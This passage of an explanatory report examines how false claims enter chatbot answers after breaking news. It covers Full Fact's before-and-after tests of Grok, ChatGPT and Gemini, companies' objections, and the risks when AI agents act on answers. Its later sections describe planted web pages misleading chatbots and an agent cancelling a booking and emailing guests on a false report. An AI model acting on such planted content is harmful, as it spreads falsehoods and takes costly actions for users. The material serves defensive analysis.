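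However, the simulation leaves out the hardest part of breaking news, finding out what happened, because the mitigator has accurate pages ready from the first turn. The disinformer also gets no head start, and searchers don't lose interest. The simulated web consists of Wikipedia pages on opposing subjects, such as optimism and pessimism, so neither side is false. The results are a reasonable guide to the order in which to publish existing material, but not to whether accurate information will prevail over false information on the first evening of a news event.

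*Datavoidant* (Flores-Saviaga, Feng and Savage, 2022) describes an earlier tool that helps journalists find neglected subjects. In interviews for the study, independent journalists who serve underrepresented communities in the United States said that looking for data voids on Facebook usually took them days. The tool sorts posts by political topic, shows which topics have little reliable material, and gives journalists a private space to plan what to write. The 22 journalists who evaluated it said it made them faster and more confident. The study tested the interface, so it doesn't show that anyone found the resulting articles or that they filled any voids. The tool seems better suited to the months before an election than to the hours after an attack.

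### How a fact-check reaches a chatbot's answer

If a false claim has already reached chatbots, a fact-check can change their answers only after four steps. First, the fact-checker must publish it, which typically takes days. Second, a search engine must index it. This took up to 48 hours for Guerra and colleagues' pages on an established site, though an engine probably visits a well-known fact-checker more often. Third, the chatbot must retrieve the fact-check. A fact-check may be easier to retrieve than ordinary news because it usually repeats the words of the false claim, which match the questions of people who believe that claim. Finally, the chatbot must use the fact-check rather than the planted page that appears with it in the search results.

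A failure at any step leaves the old answer in place. Suppose a published fact-check has a 90% chance of being in the index by evening, an 80% chance of being retrieved if it is indexed, and an 80% chance of being followed by the chatbot if it is retrieved. It would then correct about 58% of that evening's answers (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). A chatbot that answers without searching never retrieves the fact-check.

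Full Fact has tested whether AI models' answers change after it publishes an article. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models just before publishing the article and again afterwards. They used Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), all through the companies' interfaces for software developers.

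In results published in August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and 6 from after. Some entries cover several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all identified a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate or judge whether 39 errors is a lot.

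Comparing the two rounds is more useful. Every model that had been wrong about the aeroplane window answered correctly after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented incident in Parliament. This is good evidence that a single article can change an answer.

Fact-checks didn't always correct the answers. Two Gemini models kept calling an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission real, while another Gemini model and Grok used the fact-check and answered correctly. Five of the six later entries were old errors that persisted. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

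The fall from 33 entries to 6 doesn't show that fact-checks fix more than 80% of errors. Full Fact doesn't say how often the models gave no clear answer the second time, or how long it waited before asking again. It also had no comparison group of claims without a fact-check, so other outlets' reporting may have produced some of the improvement.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the test. OpenAI said that the developer interface doesn't reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. The second objection is important because 27 of the 33 earlier entries concern pictures or video. A model that can't open a post may be producing an answer without having received the image. That answer would still be bad, since it could have disclosed that the image was missing, but it would be weak evidence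 of how well the model judges images.

Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel that most people don't use, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them again. That is reassuring about current answers, but Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact-checks were already online. The check therefore can't show how the website would have answered before the fact-checks appeared. Full Fact replied that it can't tell which version people get in an app, and one of the models it tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to what was then Google's newest generation. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

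As in the NPR test, fact-checkers had investigated each claim before anyone asked the chatbots about it, so the test is better evidence about correction than about the first hours of a coverage gap.

### People and software that have already acted

People who have already searched will see a corrected answer only if they ask again, and those who think the question is settled have little reason to. In the invented example, a reliable report that becomes findable at hour 10 can protect the 273,000 searches still to come, but not the 414,000 made while only the planted page was available. Some of those earlier searchers will see the truth elsewhere.

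A chatbot company could do more than a newspaper can to correct a false story after people have read it, because it may have a record of which pages its chatbot used for each answer. When a page turns out to be false, the company could find the affected conversations and add a correction. But it would have to keep and search records of what people asked, which many users would dislike, and the correction might reach people days after they had passed the story on.

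The problem is worse when software acts on an answer. An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as write text. It can buy goods, send messages or trade shares, for example. If a planted page reports an attack near a hotel, an agent might cancel its user's booking and email the other guests. A correction an hour later would not recover the room if someone else had taken it, or stop the guests from forwarding the email. In 2016, the denial of a false press release about Vinci came too late for people who had already sold their shares because of it.

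Full Fact and Guerra et al. measured what chatbots wrote, so their results don't show how often an agent would act on a planted page. An agent might check more carefully than a chatbot before spending money, or it might pass a false claim through several steps without a person reading it.

The rule for holding pages also applies here, but errors do more harm, so an agent should often wait even when a page is unlikely to be false. If the page is an hour old and no other source confirms it, the agent should usually ask the user before acting. It should also record which page prompted each action, so that after a correction it is at least clear which orders to cancel and whom to tell.
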